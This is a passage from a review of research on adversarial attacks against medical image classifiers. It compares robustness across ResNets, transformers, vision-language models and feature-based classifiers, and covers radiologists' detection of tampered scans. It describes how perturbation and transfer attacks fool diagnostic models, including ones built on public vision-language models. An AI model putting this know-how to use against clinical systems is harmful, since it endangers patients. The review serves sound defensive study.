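Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, compared five networks of different depths. Four belonged to the ResNet family, with 8, 20, 32 and 50 layers, and the other was a plain network with five convolutional layers. (A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image to pick out local patterns.) They trained each network from scratch ten times on chest X-rays, skin photographs and cross-sectional scans of the retina. On unaltered images, all five were between 95% and 98% accurate. Under a white-box PGD attack, their accuracies were:

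| Images and budget (in brightness levels) | Plain, 5 layers | ResNet-8 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, 1 | 88.4% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Skin photographs, 0.1 | 92.6% | 53.3% | 38.2% | 41.8% | 43.6% |
| Retinal scans, 2 | 78.4% | 55.9% | 35.2% | 38.0% | 36.1% |

The plain network was far more robust on all three tasks, and Rodriguez and colleagues advise medical teams that lack the means to defend a classifier to choose the smallest network that performs well enough. The table shows the largest difference for each task, because they picked the attack budget with the widest gap between the best and worst networks.

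Size is probably not the cause. From 20 layers upwards, extra depth made the networks more fragile only on chest X-rays. The large jump is between the plain network and the ResNets, which differ in more than depth. Unlike the plain network, ResNets have shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layers that follow. The plain network also uses unusually wide filters, 7 pixels by 7, and doubles their number at every layer. That implies about 8.5 million filter weights, probably more than the whole of ResNet-8 has. If so, the number of parameters cannot explain why ResNet-8 was so much easier to fool.

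Rodriguez and colleagues also mapped which pixels most affected each network's answer. In the plain network, these pixels clustered in the regions that matter for the diagnosis, while in ResNet-50 they were scattered over areas with no diagnostic value. This fits the theory that fragile networks rely more on faint patterns people cannot see, but the maps don't show which part of a network's design causes this. Adversarial training of the ResNets also changed the robustness ranking, and ResNet-50 was then the most robust of them on retinal scans.

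### Attacks by someone without the parameters

The attacker knew the classifier's parameters in all of these experiments except the black-box tests by Finlayson and colleagues. Even in those tests the attacker had a lot of help, because the surrogate shared the target's architecture, pretraining on everyday photographs and medical training data. Bortsova and colleagues varied these conditions one at a time.

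They used two architectures, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and microscope images of lymph nodes that might contain breast cancer. Some of the networks had pretraining on ImageNet and others started from random parameters. With an ε of 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, the target's AUC, averaged over FGSM and PGD, was:

| Target and surrogate | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Lymph nodes |
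|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, pretrained target | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| No attack, target without pretraining | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same architecture, both pretrained | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Same architecture, neither pretrained | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same architecture, only target pretrained | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Different architecture, both pretrained | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Different architecture, neither pretrained | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
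| Different architecture, only target pretrained | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

On retinal photographs, the outcome ranged from total failure to an AUC of 0.86, which is still usable. Shared pretraining made the greatest difference there. When the attacker's network and the target were both pretrained on ImageNet, the attack did serious damage even when their architectures differed, perhaps because networks with the same starting point remain similar after they learn a medical task. On lymph node images, however, shared pretraining made attacks less effective. Pretraining had not improved accuracy on that task either, and across the three tasks, it helped the attacker more where it improved the classifier more.

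The attack's success also depended on the surrogate's training data. Bortsova and colleagues split each collection into two halves with no patients in common and trained the target on one half. Surrogates with the same architecture as the target were much less effective when trained on the other half, even though both halves came from the same source. When the architectures also differed, changing the data weakened the attack further only on retinal photographs. An attacker with data from a different hospital would presumably do even worse, but the researchers did not test this.

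A stronger white-box attack does not always transfer better. In tests on retinal photographs with networks that had no pretraining, FGSM lowered the AUC from 0.86 to 0.44, while PGD, the stronger attack, lowered it only to 0.56. PGD may fit its perturbation too closely to the surrogate.

Given these results, the near-total black-box failures of 2018 look like the worst case for a defender, but they are still relevant because many medical classifiers have come close to it. Finlayson and colleagues observed that nearly all of the most successful published classifiers started from one of a few networks pretrained on ImageNet, and many teams use the same public image collections.

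### What counts as a failure on a chest X-ray?

A chest X-ray can show several diseases at once, and radiologists often disagree about them. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (2023), argue that earlier studies mostly ignored these facts. They reviewed 16 papers from 2018 to 2021, including those of Finlayson and colleagues and Ma and colleagues. Nine reduced the task to two possible answers, and nine tested only one architecture. Only five considered an attacker without full knowledge of the classifier, and all 16 drew conclusions from a single collection of X-rays.

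Ghamizi and colleagues tested six DenseNet-121 networks, each trained on a different collection or mixture of collections and able to report up to 18 findings. They scored each network by comparing the k findings it rated most probable with the k correct ones. Under white-box PGD with a budget of 1/255, which network was most robust depended on k. For k = 1, the network trained on ChestX-ray14, the collection that Finlayson and colleagues and Ma and colleagues had used, scored 13.8%, and one trained on CheXpert scored 1.6%. For k = 3, a network trained on PadChest scored highest at 34.9%, overtaking the ChestX-ray14 network, which scored 21.4%.

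They also point out that some errors are worse than others, since confusing two diseases that often occur together or need the same treatment may do little harm. They therefore ran targeted attacks that pushed each network towards findings that rarely accompany the correct one. These attacks lowered the ChestX-ray14 network's score for k = 1 from 13.8% to 2.7%. None of the usual error measures tracked how implausible the false findings were.

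Ghamizi and colleagues conclude from the higher scores that earlier reports of 100% success for PGD on chest X-rays are "far from true". Judging by their own figures, however, their untargeted attack seems to have been too weak to show this. Any perturbation that forces a particular wrong finding also counts as an untargeted success, so a full-strength untargeted attack should do at least as much damage as a targeted one. In one test, the average score for k = 1 rose from 3.8% to 8.1% as the budget grew from 0.5/255 to 4/255. A larger budget cannot help the classifier if the attacker searches well, since every smaller perturbation remains available. Ghamizi and colleagues suspect that 25 steps of PGD were too few.

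The scoring rule is also hard to interpret because it doesn't specify which findings make up the correct k when an X-ray shows fewer than k diseases. The tables omit scores on unaltered X-rays, so readers can't tell how much of the loss came from the attack. The paper's criticism of earlier methods is more convincing than its evidence that some networks resist attack.

More recently, Pal and colleagues compared FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack with their own attack, which uses an image generator guided by a text description. They adjusted the numerical form of that description until the classifier gave a wrong answer. This attack did the most damage in their tests, lowering the AUC to between 0.39 and 0.56 for atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) and to between 0.44 and 0.49 for a classifier of 15 diseases.

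A classifier with an AUC near 0.5 is useless, but PGD had driven AUCs to zero in experiments by Finlayson and colleagues and by Ma and colleagues. PGD was probably less effective here because of its settings or the classifiers under attack, rather than a limit of the method. In the test with 15 diseases, Pal and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier missed every disease that was present, so an attack that hid one of two diseases would count as a failure.

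### Vision transformers

Most of the classifiers described so far are convolutional networks. Since about 2020, many researchers have switched to vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and let each patch draw on information from others, even distant ones. Some early studies found transformers harder to fool. However, *AMGAA*, a 2026 paper on attacking them, describes the question as unresolved and cites evidence that they may be weaker against attacks on individual patches. *A Verifiable Framework for Brain Tumor Classification*, also from 2026, finds no general advantage for transformers in the literature.

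In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem (2026) tested classifiers that detect malaria parasites in images of blood cells. They compared two small transformers, ViT-Tiny and Swin-Tiny, with MobileNetV3, a convolutional network designed for phones. They also compressed the transformers to fit them on portable devices, storing their parameters as 8-bit integers.

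Hasan and colleagues attacked MobileNetV3, ViT-Tiny and a compressed Swin-Tiny using PGD with 20 steps and an ε of 0.03, and the accuracy of all three fell to 0%. Under FGSM, the compressed Swin-Tiny had kept an accuracy of 68%, while the uncompressed version fell to 15%. Hasan and colleagues attribute the 68% to gradient masking, in which the gradient at the original image, the only one FGSM uses, points in a poor direction for the attack even though effective perturbations exist nearby. A classifier tested only against FGSM may therefore look much safer than it is.

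The compressed Swin-Tiny did better against an attacker who lacked its parameters. When Hasan and colleagues computed the perturbations on a surrogate, MobileNetV3, Swin-Tiny's accuracy was 81%, compared with 97.9% on unaltered images. Transformers may be more resistant to such attacks, or the perturbations may have transferred poorly because the two networks are so different. Repeating the test with another transformer as the surrogate would help separate these explanations.

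Shams, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?*, attacked medical transformers by adjusting a source image's pixels until its deep features resembled those of a target image with a different diagnosis. With an ε of 0.02, the accuracy of a transformer that graded diabetic retinopathy on a five-point scale fell from 81.3% to between 5% and 6%. About three-quarters of the altered images received the target's grade.

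Raising ε to 0.10 hardly changed the result, so the method had already done nearly all the damage it could at the smaller budget. The effect varied between tasks. On small images of skin lesions, another transformer was still 51.5% accurate at an ε of 0.10, down from 74.3%.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks succeeded more often on transformers than on convolutional networks across four medical image collections, and that perturbations transferred between transformers more than 90% of the time. These results are weak evidence that transformers are more vulnerable, because all the networks still had their ImageNet parameters and had never learned the medical tasks. The success rate was the share of altered images that a network misclassified, and a network that hasn't learned the diagnoses will misclassify most images without any attack.

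For transformers, the success rate had almost no correlation with the size of the perturbation (0.01), whereas a working attack normally does more damage when the perturbation is larger. Six attack methods also transferred at nearly identical rates, between 80.5% and 81.4%, so we can't tell from these figures which kind of network is more fragile.

### Models that answer questions about images

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and produces a written answer. Developers often start from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, and train it further on medical material. The attack works much as it does on a classifier, because the model assigns a probability to each successive piece of its answer and an attacker can compute how the pixels affect those probabilities.

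In *SafeMed-R1*, Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Qwen, a family of vision-language models with public parameters, to answer questions about medical images. Their dataset had almost 89,000 image-question pairs across eight kinds of imaging, from CT scans to microscopy. With ordinary training, the models answered about 95% of the test questions correctly, but only about 25% when PGD had altered the images. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 84%. Models trained to write out their reasoning also withstood attacks better than those that were not.

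*MedFM-Robust* (2026) compares five vision-language models under perturbations of increasing severity. The general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the most questions correctly on clean images, 67.0%, but lost 36.1 percentage points under perturbation. The medical models and GPT-4o-mini each lost fewer than eight. But a version of MedGemma, a medical model, that was further trained to locate named structures in images fell from 65.4% to 22.3% on that task under perturbation. These figures measure general sensitivity to altered images rather than the worst an attacker could do, so they are not comparable with results under PGD.

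Systems built on models with public parameters may be easier to attack from outside. An attacker who knows which model a hospital's system started from can use that model as a surrogate, much as Bortsova and colleagues used networks with the same pretraining. It is uncertain whether attacks would transfer as well as they did on retinal photographs, because the networks in that study were much smaller and produced only a diagnosis.

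## Do classifiers built on hand-designed features resist the same attacks?

A feature-based classifier reduces an image to a few dozen or a few hundred measurements and classifies it from those alone. This reduction could block an attack by discarding pixel changes as small as one or two brightness levels. It could also leave the attacker without a gradient, because some of the measurements change in jumps rather than smoothly when pixels change.

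### What a small change does to a feature

Averaging gives the clearest protection. If no pixel changes by more than ε, the mean brightness of a region can't change by more than ε either, however the attacker arranges the changes. A linear classifier that works on raw pixels has no such limit, because many tiny effects can add up.

Binning can also absorb small changes, because many texture measurements sort brightness values into bins before counting them. Zwanenburg, Leger and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing robustness of radiomic features by image perturbation*, used bins 6 to 24 units wide on the brightness scale of CT scans. Raising a value by one unit moves it to the next bin only if it was at the top of its own, which is true of about one value in six with the narrowest bins and one in 24 with the widest.

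Local binary patterns behave quite differently. *Deep Neural Networks Fused with Textures for Image Classification* (2023) gives the usual formula for turning the comparisons between a pixel and its eight neighbours into a code:

code = Σ_i q(p_i − p_c) · 2^i, for i from 0 to 7, where q(d) = 1 if d ≥ 0 and q(d) = 0 otherwise

p_c is the brightness of the centre pixel and p_i that of neighbour i. In a flat patch of 3 by 3 pixels, all with a brightness of 100, every difference p_i − p_c is zero, so every digit is 1 and the code is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 128 = 255. Raising the centre pixel to 101 changes every difference to −1 and every digit to 0, so the code drops to 0, even though the mean brightness of the patch rises by only 1/9 of a level.

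The problem remains when the classifier receives a histogram of the codes in a region, as it usually does, instead of the individual codes. In a larger flat area, raising every second pixel in every second row by one level changes a quarter of the codes from 255 to 0 but raises the mean brightness by only a quarter of a level.

Real scans are rarely this flat. They contain noise, so the codes in smooth regions are already somewhat random, and a classifier trained on such scans may have learned to give those codes little weight. A one-level change also alters few of the comparisons along a strong edge, where neighbouring pixels differ by tens of levels. The example therefore shows that tiny changes to an image can greatly alter a hand-designed feature, but not that an attacker can use this to obtain a chosen diagnosis.

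*Learning deep forest with multi-scale Local Binary Pattern features for face anti-spoofing* (2019) argues that Local Binary Pattern features help against attacks because nobody can reconstruct the original image from them. This isn't much of an obstacle, since an attacker already has the image and can recompute the features after each change.

Most radiomic features withstand ordinary noise. Zwanenburg and colleagues measured 4,032 features of tumours in CT scans of 31 patients with lung cancer and 19 with head and neck cancer. They altered each scan repeatedly and called a feature robust if its intraclass correlation was at least 0.90, meaning that roughly at least 90% of the variation in its values came from differences between patients rather than from the alterations. With added noise alone, 96.6% of the features were robust in the lung group and 99.3% in the head and neck group.

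The figures fell to 45.1% and 30.7% when the researchers also shifted the image slightly and changed the size and edge of the tumour outline. Leaving out the noise made almost no difference. The outline may therefore be a weaker point than the pixel values, particularly if a deep network draws it, because an attacker could then attack that network instead of the classifier.

However, random noise is a poor guide to what an attacker can do, because the harm comes mainly from how the pixel changes are arranged. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) instead computes 93 radiomic features for 723 pairs of original and attacked CT images, and compares how far each feature moved in successful and unsuccessful attacks. Those attacks targeted a deep network, though, so the comparison can identify features that shift when the network fails, but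 not whether a classifier built on those features would fail too.

### Does an attacker need a gradient?

Many feature-based classifiers do have a gradient, at least with respect to their features. A support vector machine with a common type of kernel, a function that measures how similar two cases are, gives a new case x the score

s(x) = Σ_j a_j · exp(−γ‖x − x_j‖²) + b

where the x_j are training cases that the classifier has stored, the a_j are their weights, and γ and b are constants. The score changes smoothly as x changes, so an attacker can calculate which changes to the features would lower it fastest.

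Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, used gradients in this way against several kinds of classifier, including support vector machines and neural networks. They mainly tested programs that detect malicious PDF files, and found these detectors easy to evade. 2017 is the date of the online copy; the work itself is older. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (January 2014) already discusses evasion attacks on support vector machines as recent work, and reports success on handwritten digits and PDF files, with both linear and non-linear kernels. These older learning methods were therefore known to be vulnerable before deep networks became standard in medical imaging.

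For an image classifier with hand-designed features, the attacker must also find pixel changes that produce the desired feature changes. How hard this is depends on the features. HOG sums the strengths of edges in each direction, and these vary smoothly with the pixels except where an edge crosses from one direction bin to another, so an attacker could calculate a gradient through most of the pipeline. A local binary pattern code changes only when a comparison flips, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the attacker no guidance.

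A decision tree's output also changes in jumps, because each branch only checks whether a feature exceeds a threshold. *Leveraging Statistical Invariants to Fortify CNN-Based Medical Diagnostics Against Adversarial Perturbations* (Chahid, Chahid and colleagues, 2026) calls random forests inherently resistant to gradient-based attacks for this reason. *Adversarial-Aware Deep Learning System* goes further and argues that perturbations computed against a deep network do not affect a random forest at all.

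Neither argument rules out other kinds of attack. Chahid and colleagues gave their attacker the gradients of a deep network but no knowledge of the forest, which was used to detect tampering, not to make a diagnosis. An attacker also does not need the target's gradient, and can instead compute a perturbation on a surrogate model or try changes and observe the target's output. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2017 experiment in which Hayes and Danezis fooled random forests, support vector machines and nearest-neighbour classifiers using only their output scores. Those classifiers worked on raw pixels rather than hand-designed features. *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (Han and Rubinstein, 2017) also lists decision trees and nearest neighbours among the methods that earlier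 researchers had easily fooled.

The learning method matters less if the features are unstable. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, describes an attack on a robot's vision system that applied support vector machines to deep features to recognise 28 household objects. With large enough perturbations, the deep features of an altered picture became indistinguishable from those of the target object, though the picture still looked nothing like that object. No learning method could have separated the two from those features alone. Whether hand-designed features are harder to manipulate remains an open question.

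### Perturbations from a deep network, tested on HOG

Hsain and colleagues tested whether attacks computed on a deep network also fool classifiers built on hand-designed features. They used the ten-class CIFAR-10 photographs, enlarged from 32 by 32 to 64 by 64 pixels. They computed perturbations using FGSM and ten steps of PGD on VGG16, a deep network that classified 89% of test pictures correctly, then extracted HOG features from greyscale versions of the altered pictures. Four standard classifiers and a small neural network, all trained on the HOG features of unaltered pictures, then classified the altered ones.

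They tried seven versions of HOG at a budget of 4/255, and one of them again at 8/255. For comparison, they also tested the VGG16 perturbations on AlexNet, an older deep network. The most accurate version of HOG gave these results at 4/255:

| Classifier | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel support vector machine on HOG | 86.2% | 59.8% | 73.0% |
| Nearest neighbours on HOG | 71.6% | 59.7% | 65.2% |
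| Small neural network on HOG | 64.8% | 45.2% | 53.2% |
| Linear support vector machine on HOG | 49.7% | 36.1% | 42.8% |
| Decision tree on HOG | 41.2% | 20.2% | 24.7% |
| AlexNet | 90% | 77% | 83% |
| VGG16, the surrogate | 98% | about 18% | about 1% |

Under FGSM, AlexNet lost 14% of its original accuracy. Nearest neighbours lost 17%, the kernel support vector machine 31% and the decision tree 51%. Hsain and colleagues conclude that HOG offers no inherent defence, and that vulnerability to adversarial examples is a fundamental property of image classification.

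The first conclusion is better supported than the second, but the accuracies in the table are misleading. Hsain and colleagues attacked the full training set and also trained the final classifiers on it, so the scores appear to come from pictures that the classifiers had already learned. They also report cross-validated accuracy, for which a classifier learns from four-fifths of the pictures and classifies the rest, but only for a simpler version of HOG. Comparing the figures for that version gives a very different picture:

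| Classifier on HOG | Unaltered, pictures not used in training | Unaltered, training pictures | FGSM at 4/255 | FGSM at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel support vector machine | 33.4% | 74.3% | 31.0% | 13.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 26.9% | 54.3% | 30.4% | 13.9% |
| Linear support vector machine | 41.3% | 42.0% | 27.4% | 17.7% |
| Decision tree | 23.4% | 35.2% | 20.8% | 14.9% |

The kernel support vector machine classified 74.3% of the training pictures correctly but only 33.4% of new ones, so most of its training accuracy came from memorization. At the smaller budget, the attack reduced its accuracy to about the level it had on new, unaltered pictures. The same is true of nearest neighbours and the decision tree. The perturbation may only have changed the training pictures enough that memorization no longer helped. Random noise of the same size might also have done this, but Hsain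 and colleagues did not test it.

The linear support vector machine had memorised almost nothing, so its drop in accuracy from 42.0% to 27.4% is much stronger evidence that the attack transfers. At 8/255, all four classifiers did far worse than on new pictures, scoring close to the 10% expected from guessing. HOG doesn't block these perturbations, but we can't tell from this experiment whether it weakens them compared with a deep network, because AlexNet had memorised much less than the kernel support vector machine (it scored 90% on training pictures and 84% on test pictures) and their losses are therefore not comparable.

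Across different versions of HOG, Hsain and colleagues found almost no correlation between robustness and either the number of direction bins or the size of the cells (the small squares in which HOG counts edges). If coarse binning filtered out an attack, fewer bins or larger cells should have helped. Adjusting contrast over larger blocks of cells did help. The kernel support vector machine kept 42% of its accuracy under FGSM with blocks of one cell and 69% with blocks of three by three. The researchers suggest that larger blocks may smooth out fine patterns. Larger blocks also increased the number of features from 384 to 1,944, which may have made the training pictures easier to memorise.

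### Why FGSM transferred better than PGD

FGSM did more damage than PGD in all 40 combinations of HOG version and classifier, which Hsain and colleagues describe as a reversal of the usual order. The effect probably has more to do with transfer in general than with hand-designed features, because FGSM also did more damage to AlexNet, which does not use HOG, and Bortsova and colleagues saw the same order when attacks were transferred between deep networks on retinal photographs. Hsain and colleagues instead suggest that PGD fits its perturbation to high-level features of the surrogate that HOG discards, whereas FGSM disturbs the simple edges that HOG measures.

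FGSM might also transfer better because it changes nearly every pixel by the full budget, while PGD can leave many pixels short of the limit. Hsain and colleagues measured how similar the original and altered pictures were and got almost the same figure for both attacks, which counts against this explanation. But the figure, an average cosine similarity of 0.83 at a budget of 8/255, is surprisingly low. A similarity of 1 means that two pictures differ at most in overall brightness, and changes this small should leave ordinary photographs above 0.99. Either the researchers computed the similarity on something other than plain pixel values, or the perturbations exceeded the stated budget. If they exceeded it, the results would be weaker evidence about barely visible changes.

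The results come from a single surrogate and a single collection of everyday photographs, with no repeated runs, and it is unclear how far they apply to other hand-designed features. *Comparing LBP, HOG and Deep Features for Classification of Histopathology Images* (2018) compared three kinds of feature on microscope images of tissue. Local binary patterns gave the best accuracy, 90.5%, followed by features from a deep network at 81.1% and HOG at 34.4%. HOG's poor accuracy on new photographs therefore doesn't show that hand-designed features are generally weak. However, a change of one brightness level can overturn local binary patterns, the most accurate features in the tissue comparison.

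### Texture features that held up better

Pestana, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks*, found texture-based classifiers more robust than deep networks, although on an unusual task. They collected everyday photographs that three deep networks still classified correctly after a PGD attack, and an equal number that the networks got wrong. They trained other classifiers to tell the two groups apart. Some used 72 texture measurements from grey-level co-occurrence matrices, and others were deep networks that took the photographs as input.

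Before any further attack, the deep networks were more accurate than the feature-based classifiers, at about 88%. Pestana and colleagues then perturbed the photographs using PGD with an ε of 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness levels. The three deep networks fell to 78.9%, 67.3% and 67.1%. A random forest on the texture measurements fell only slightly, from 75.0% to 73.1%, and logistic regression (a simple linear method) fell from 66.1% to 63.7%. A support vector machine lost more, dropping from 74.0% to 68.1%.

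Pestana and colleagues do not state which model they used to compute the perturbations. If they used the deep networks under test, the attack was white-box for those networks but only a transfer attack for the texture classifiers, which would make the comparison unfair. But white-box PGD usually drives a deep network's accuracy close to zero, and these networks stayed well above that, so the perturbations may have come from other networks. In that case, every classifier faced a transfer attack. Either way, no one attacked the texture measurements directly, so the texture classifiers' small losses in accuracy can't show how well they would resist a perturbation designed for them.

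The averaging argument could explain why this result differs from that of Hsain and colleagues. Each of the 72 measurements summarises a whole photograph, whereas HOG keeps separate counts for many small cells. A perturbation has fewer ways to change 72 global measurements than hundreds of local ones. But the two studies also used different budgets, images and tasks, and neither compared local and global features under the same attack.

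Combining several kinds of feature may also help. Hsain and colleagues cite a 2020 system by Siddique and colleagues that distinguished cats from dogs using HOG together with SIFT, which describes the surroundings of distinctive points in an image. Under a strong FGSM attack it was 81.1% accurate, compared with 70.4% for a standard deep network. *Lateralized Learning for Multi-Class Visual Classification Tasks* (2023) uses the same two kinds of feature and says they should improve robustness because they change little with lighting. But resisting an attack is a different property, because a change in lighting affects neighbouring pixels in much the same way, while an adversarial perturbation can brighten one pixel and darken the next. The 2020 system also combined information at several levels of detail, so its advantage may come from its design rather than the features.

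*Now You See It, Now You Don't* (Foote, Asif and colleagues, 2021) recommends features that people can interpret, to make pathology classifiers easier to understand and harder to fool. The team trained a ResNet-18 network to find tumour cells in images of breast tissue, with an AUC of 0.96. PGD fooled it every time, even when pixels changed by no more than the smallest amount that survives rounding. A single universal perturbation flipped the network's prediction for 84.8% of the tumour images it had classified correctly. A pathologist who labelled 20 of the original images and their attacked versions twice did about equally well on both, recognising tumour in 17 and 18 of the originals and in 18 of the attacked versions each time.

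The pathologist's steady results suggest that features resembling human judgments, such as the number or size of abnormal nuclei, should resist the attack. But Foote and colleagues did not build a classifier on such features. It would need software to find and measure the nuclei, and if that software were a deep network, an attacker could try to make it miss them. Features that people can read can also be unstable. Anyone can check a local binary pattern's code by hand, but a change of one brightness level can alter it completely.

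### Direct attacks on medical systems

An attacker who knows that a system uses hand-designed features can target those features directly instead of relying on a perturbation that transfers from another model. Mohammed and colleagues (2025) tested nine classifiers that used HOG features to detect orthopaedic disease. Hsain and colleagues report that direct attacks revealed substantial vulnerability. The tests included FGSM, the basic iterative method, corrupting the training labels and copying the model. Only the first two bear on whether HOG resists small changes to an image.

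The most impressive medical result in favour of hand-designed features comes from Lal, Rehman and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack and Defence through Adversarial Training and Feature Fusion*. They combined HOG, local binary patterns and a third set of texture features with deep features from DarkNet-53, a network trained to grade diabetic retinopathy in retinal photographs. They present the combination, which reached 99.9% accuracy, as a defence against attacks. To measure how much the hand-designed features contributed, we need to separate their effect from the effects of the deep features and of adversarial training, which Lal and colleagues also tested.

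After ordinary training, DarkNet-53 classified every unaltered photograph correctly. It got none right after attacks with FGSM or DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the diagnosis, and 10% right after the researchers added speckle noise. Training on a mixture of original and attacked photographs, without hand-designed features, raised its accuracy to 92% on a similar mixture. Training on only one kind of attack gave only 52% to 66% on mixtures of original photographs and photographs altered in the same way.

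For the feature comparison, Lal and colleagues fed each set of features to three standard learning methods:

| Features | Support vector machine | Nearest neighbours | Combination of several classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed only | 82.3% | 84.1% | 85.5% |
| Deep only | 80.9% | 79.6% | 90.3% |
| Both together | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.9% |

The paper doesn't specify whether the photographs behind these figures were attacked. Some probably were, because deep features alone gave at most 90.3%, although the network had classified every unaltered photograph correctly. Without separate scores for original and attacked photographs, the 82% to 86% for hand-designed features could mean that they are moderately accurate and barely affected by the attacks, or very accurate on original photographs but wrong on many attacked ones. It is also unclear whether the deep features came from a network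 that had undergone adversarial training. Hsain and colleagues assume it had and attribute most of the robustness to that training and to the deep features.

The jump to 99.9% could also be due to overlap between the training and test sets. Lal and colleagues started with 1,000 photographs and created 6,497 by flipping and rotating them. If versions of the same photograph ended up in both sets, a classifier with more features could score higher by recognising individual eyes, even if it were no harder to fool.

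## Can tampering be detected from the image or from the classifier's output?

Papers on adversarial attacks usually print the original image next to the altered one as evidence that the perturbation is invisible. Gabriel and Yusuf did this with their chest X-rays, and amplified the difference tenfold to show the added pattern, which was strongest in the anatomically informative parts of the image. They relied on their own visual inspection, but a hospital would need to know whether a reader who sees only the altered image would notice anything.

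### Perturbations too small to see

Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, ran a very small test of whether a doctor could see the tampering. They had trained classifiers to distinguish three subtypes of kidney cancer on microscope slides. They used PGD to alter each of three image tiles at 50 strengths (ε) from 0 to 0.5, and asked one doctor, who did not know the strengths, whether any noise was visible. They fitted a curve to the answers and estimated the threshold of visibility at an ε of 0.19 for perturbations computed on a ResNet and 0.13 for those computed on a vision transformer.

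An ε of 0.0015 had already lowered the ResNet's AUC from 0.960 to 0.429, and the doctor began to see noise only when ε was more than 100 times larger. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.0015 would be less than half a brightness level, and rounding to whole levels would remove it. But even a perturbation of one full level would be more than 30 times smaller than either threshold.

A larger experiment, on bird photographs, found people much more sensitive to perturbations. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), which is mainly about a training method, includes a survey of 330 people recruited online. After seeing examples of clean and altered photographs, each person judged 50 images, made up of ten photographs in a clean version and with perturbations of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. They did poorly on the smallest perturbations,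 but spotted most of the altered photographs from 4/255 upwards and over 80% at 8/255.

That budget is about 0.03, a sixth of the doctor's threshold for the ResNet. The participants had some help because their series included the clean version of each photograph. Noise may also stand out more against sky or water than in stained tissue, which is full of fine detail. Chest X-rays have large smooth areas, so the visibility of noise there may be closer to that in the bird photographs. Still, many attacks that defeated clinical classifiers used budgets of 1/255 or less, and at those budgets even people looking for perturbations did poorly.

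Someone reading the image may be able to catch an attack without seeing the perturbation. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, argue that experts could easily catch attacks that use invisible noise, because the image would look the same and the classifier's wrong answer would not match it. This requires someone to read the image without relying on the classifier, and a task that people can do themselves. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues point out that a pathologist could not directly check a prediction of how a patient will respond to therapy.

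A reader's disagreement with the classifier is also weak evidence of tampering. A classifier that is right 95% of the time gives 500 wrong answers in 10,000 images without any attack, so a reader who disagrees with it will nearly always have found an ordinary mistake. If the reader's judgment prevails, the patient is protected in both cases, but the hospital would not learn of an attack.

### Images redrawn by generative models

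Most reader studies test a different kind of tampering, in which a generative model redraws part or all of the image. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, trained one network to insert tumours into lung CT scans and another to remove them. Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, first diagnosed 80 complete scans without knowing that the researchers had altered 60 of them. After learning about the attack, they examined another 20 scans, half of them altered.

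*Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (2021) summarises the results. In the first trial, the radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with inserted tumours and missed it in 94% of the scans with tumours removed. In the second trial, after the warning, these figures fell to 60% and 87%. The warning seems to have helped much more with inserted tumours, perhaps because a reader can inspect a suspicious tumour but has nothing to inspect where one is missing. The second trial had only five scans of each kind, so its percentages are each based on 15 readings.

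Zhou and colleagues asked five breast radiologists only whether each mammogram was real. The radiologists first looked at 100 images they knew were real. They then judged another 100 without being told that these were all real too, and three of the five called at least 40% of them fake. In the next session, half of 436 images were fake, with cancerous tissue added or removed. The radiologists spotted between 29% and 71% of the fakes.

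In a teaching session, the radiologists then saw 100 real mammograms beside their altered versions and the differences between them. On a new set of images, two radiologists spotted more fakes than before, one spotted fewer and two hardly changed. One of the two who spotted more went from 51% of fakes to 65%, but she also called more real images fake, so her overall accuracy stayed at about 57%. Only one radiologist's overall accuracy clearly improved, from 67% to 75%.

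More recent studies have tested images that are wholly synthetic. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, had two general-purpose models draw diseased chest X-rays, either from a written description alone or from a description and a real X-ray of a healthy person. Four radiologists judged 1,280 of these images mixed with 320 real ones, without knowing the proportion. *Assessing realism of artificial intelligence-generated colorectal polyp images* reports a similar test with 53 endoscopists, who judged equal numbers of real and generated pictures of growths in the colon. The results of the three studies were:

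| Altered or generated images | Readers | Fakes spotted | Real images recognised as real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, before teaching | 5 radiologists | 29% to 71% | 61% to 100% |
| Mammograms, after teaching | the same 5 | 27% to 70% | 49% to 97% |
| Chest X-rays drawn from text | 4 radiologists | 56.1% | 92.4% |
| Chest X-rays drawn from text and a real X-ray | the same 4 | 34.0% | 92.4% |
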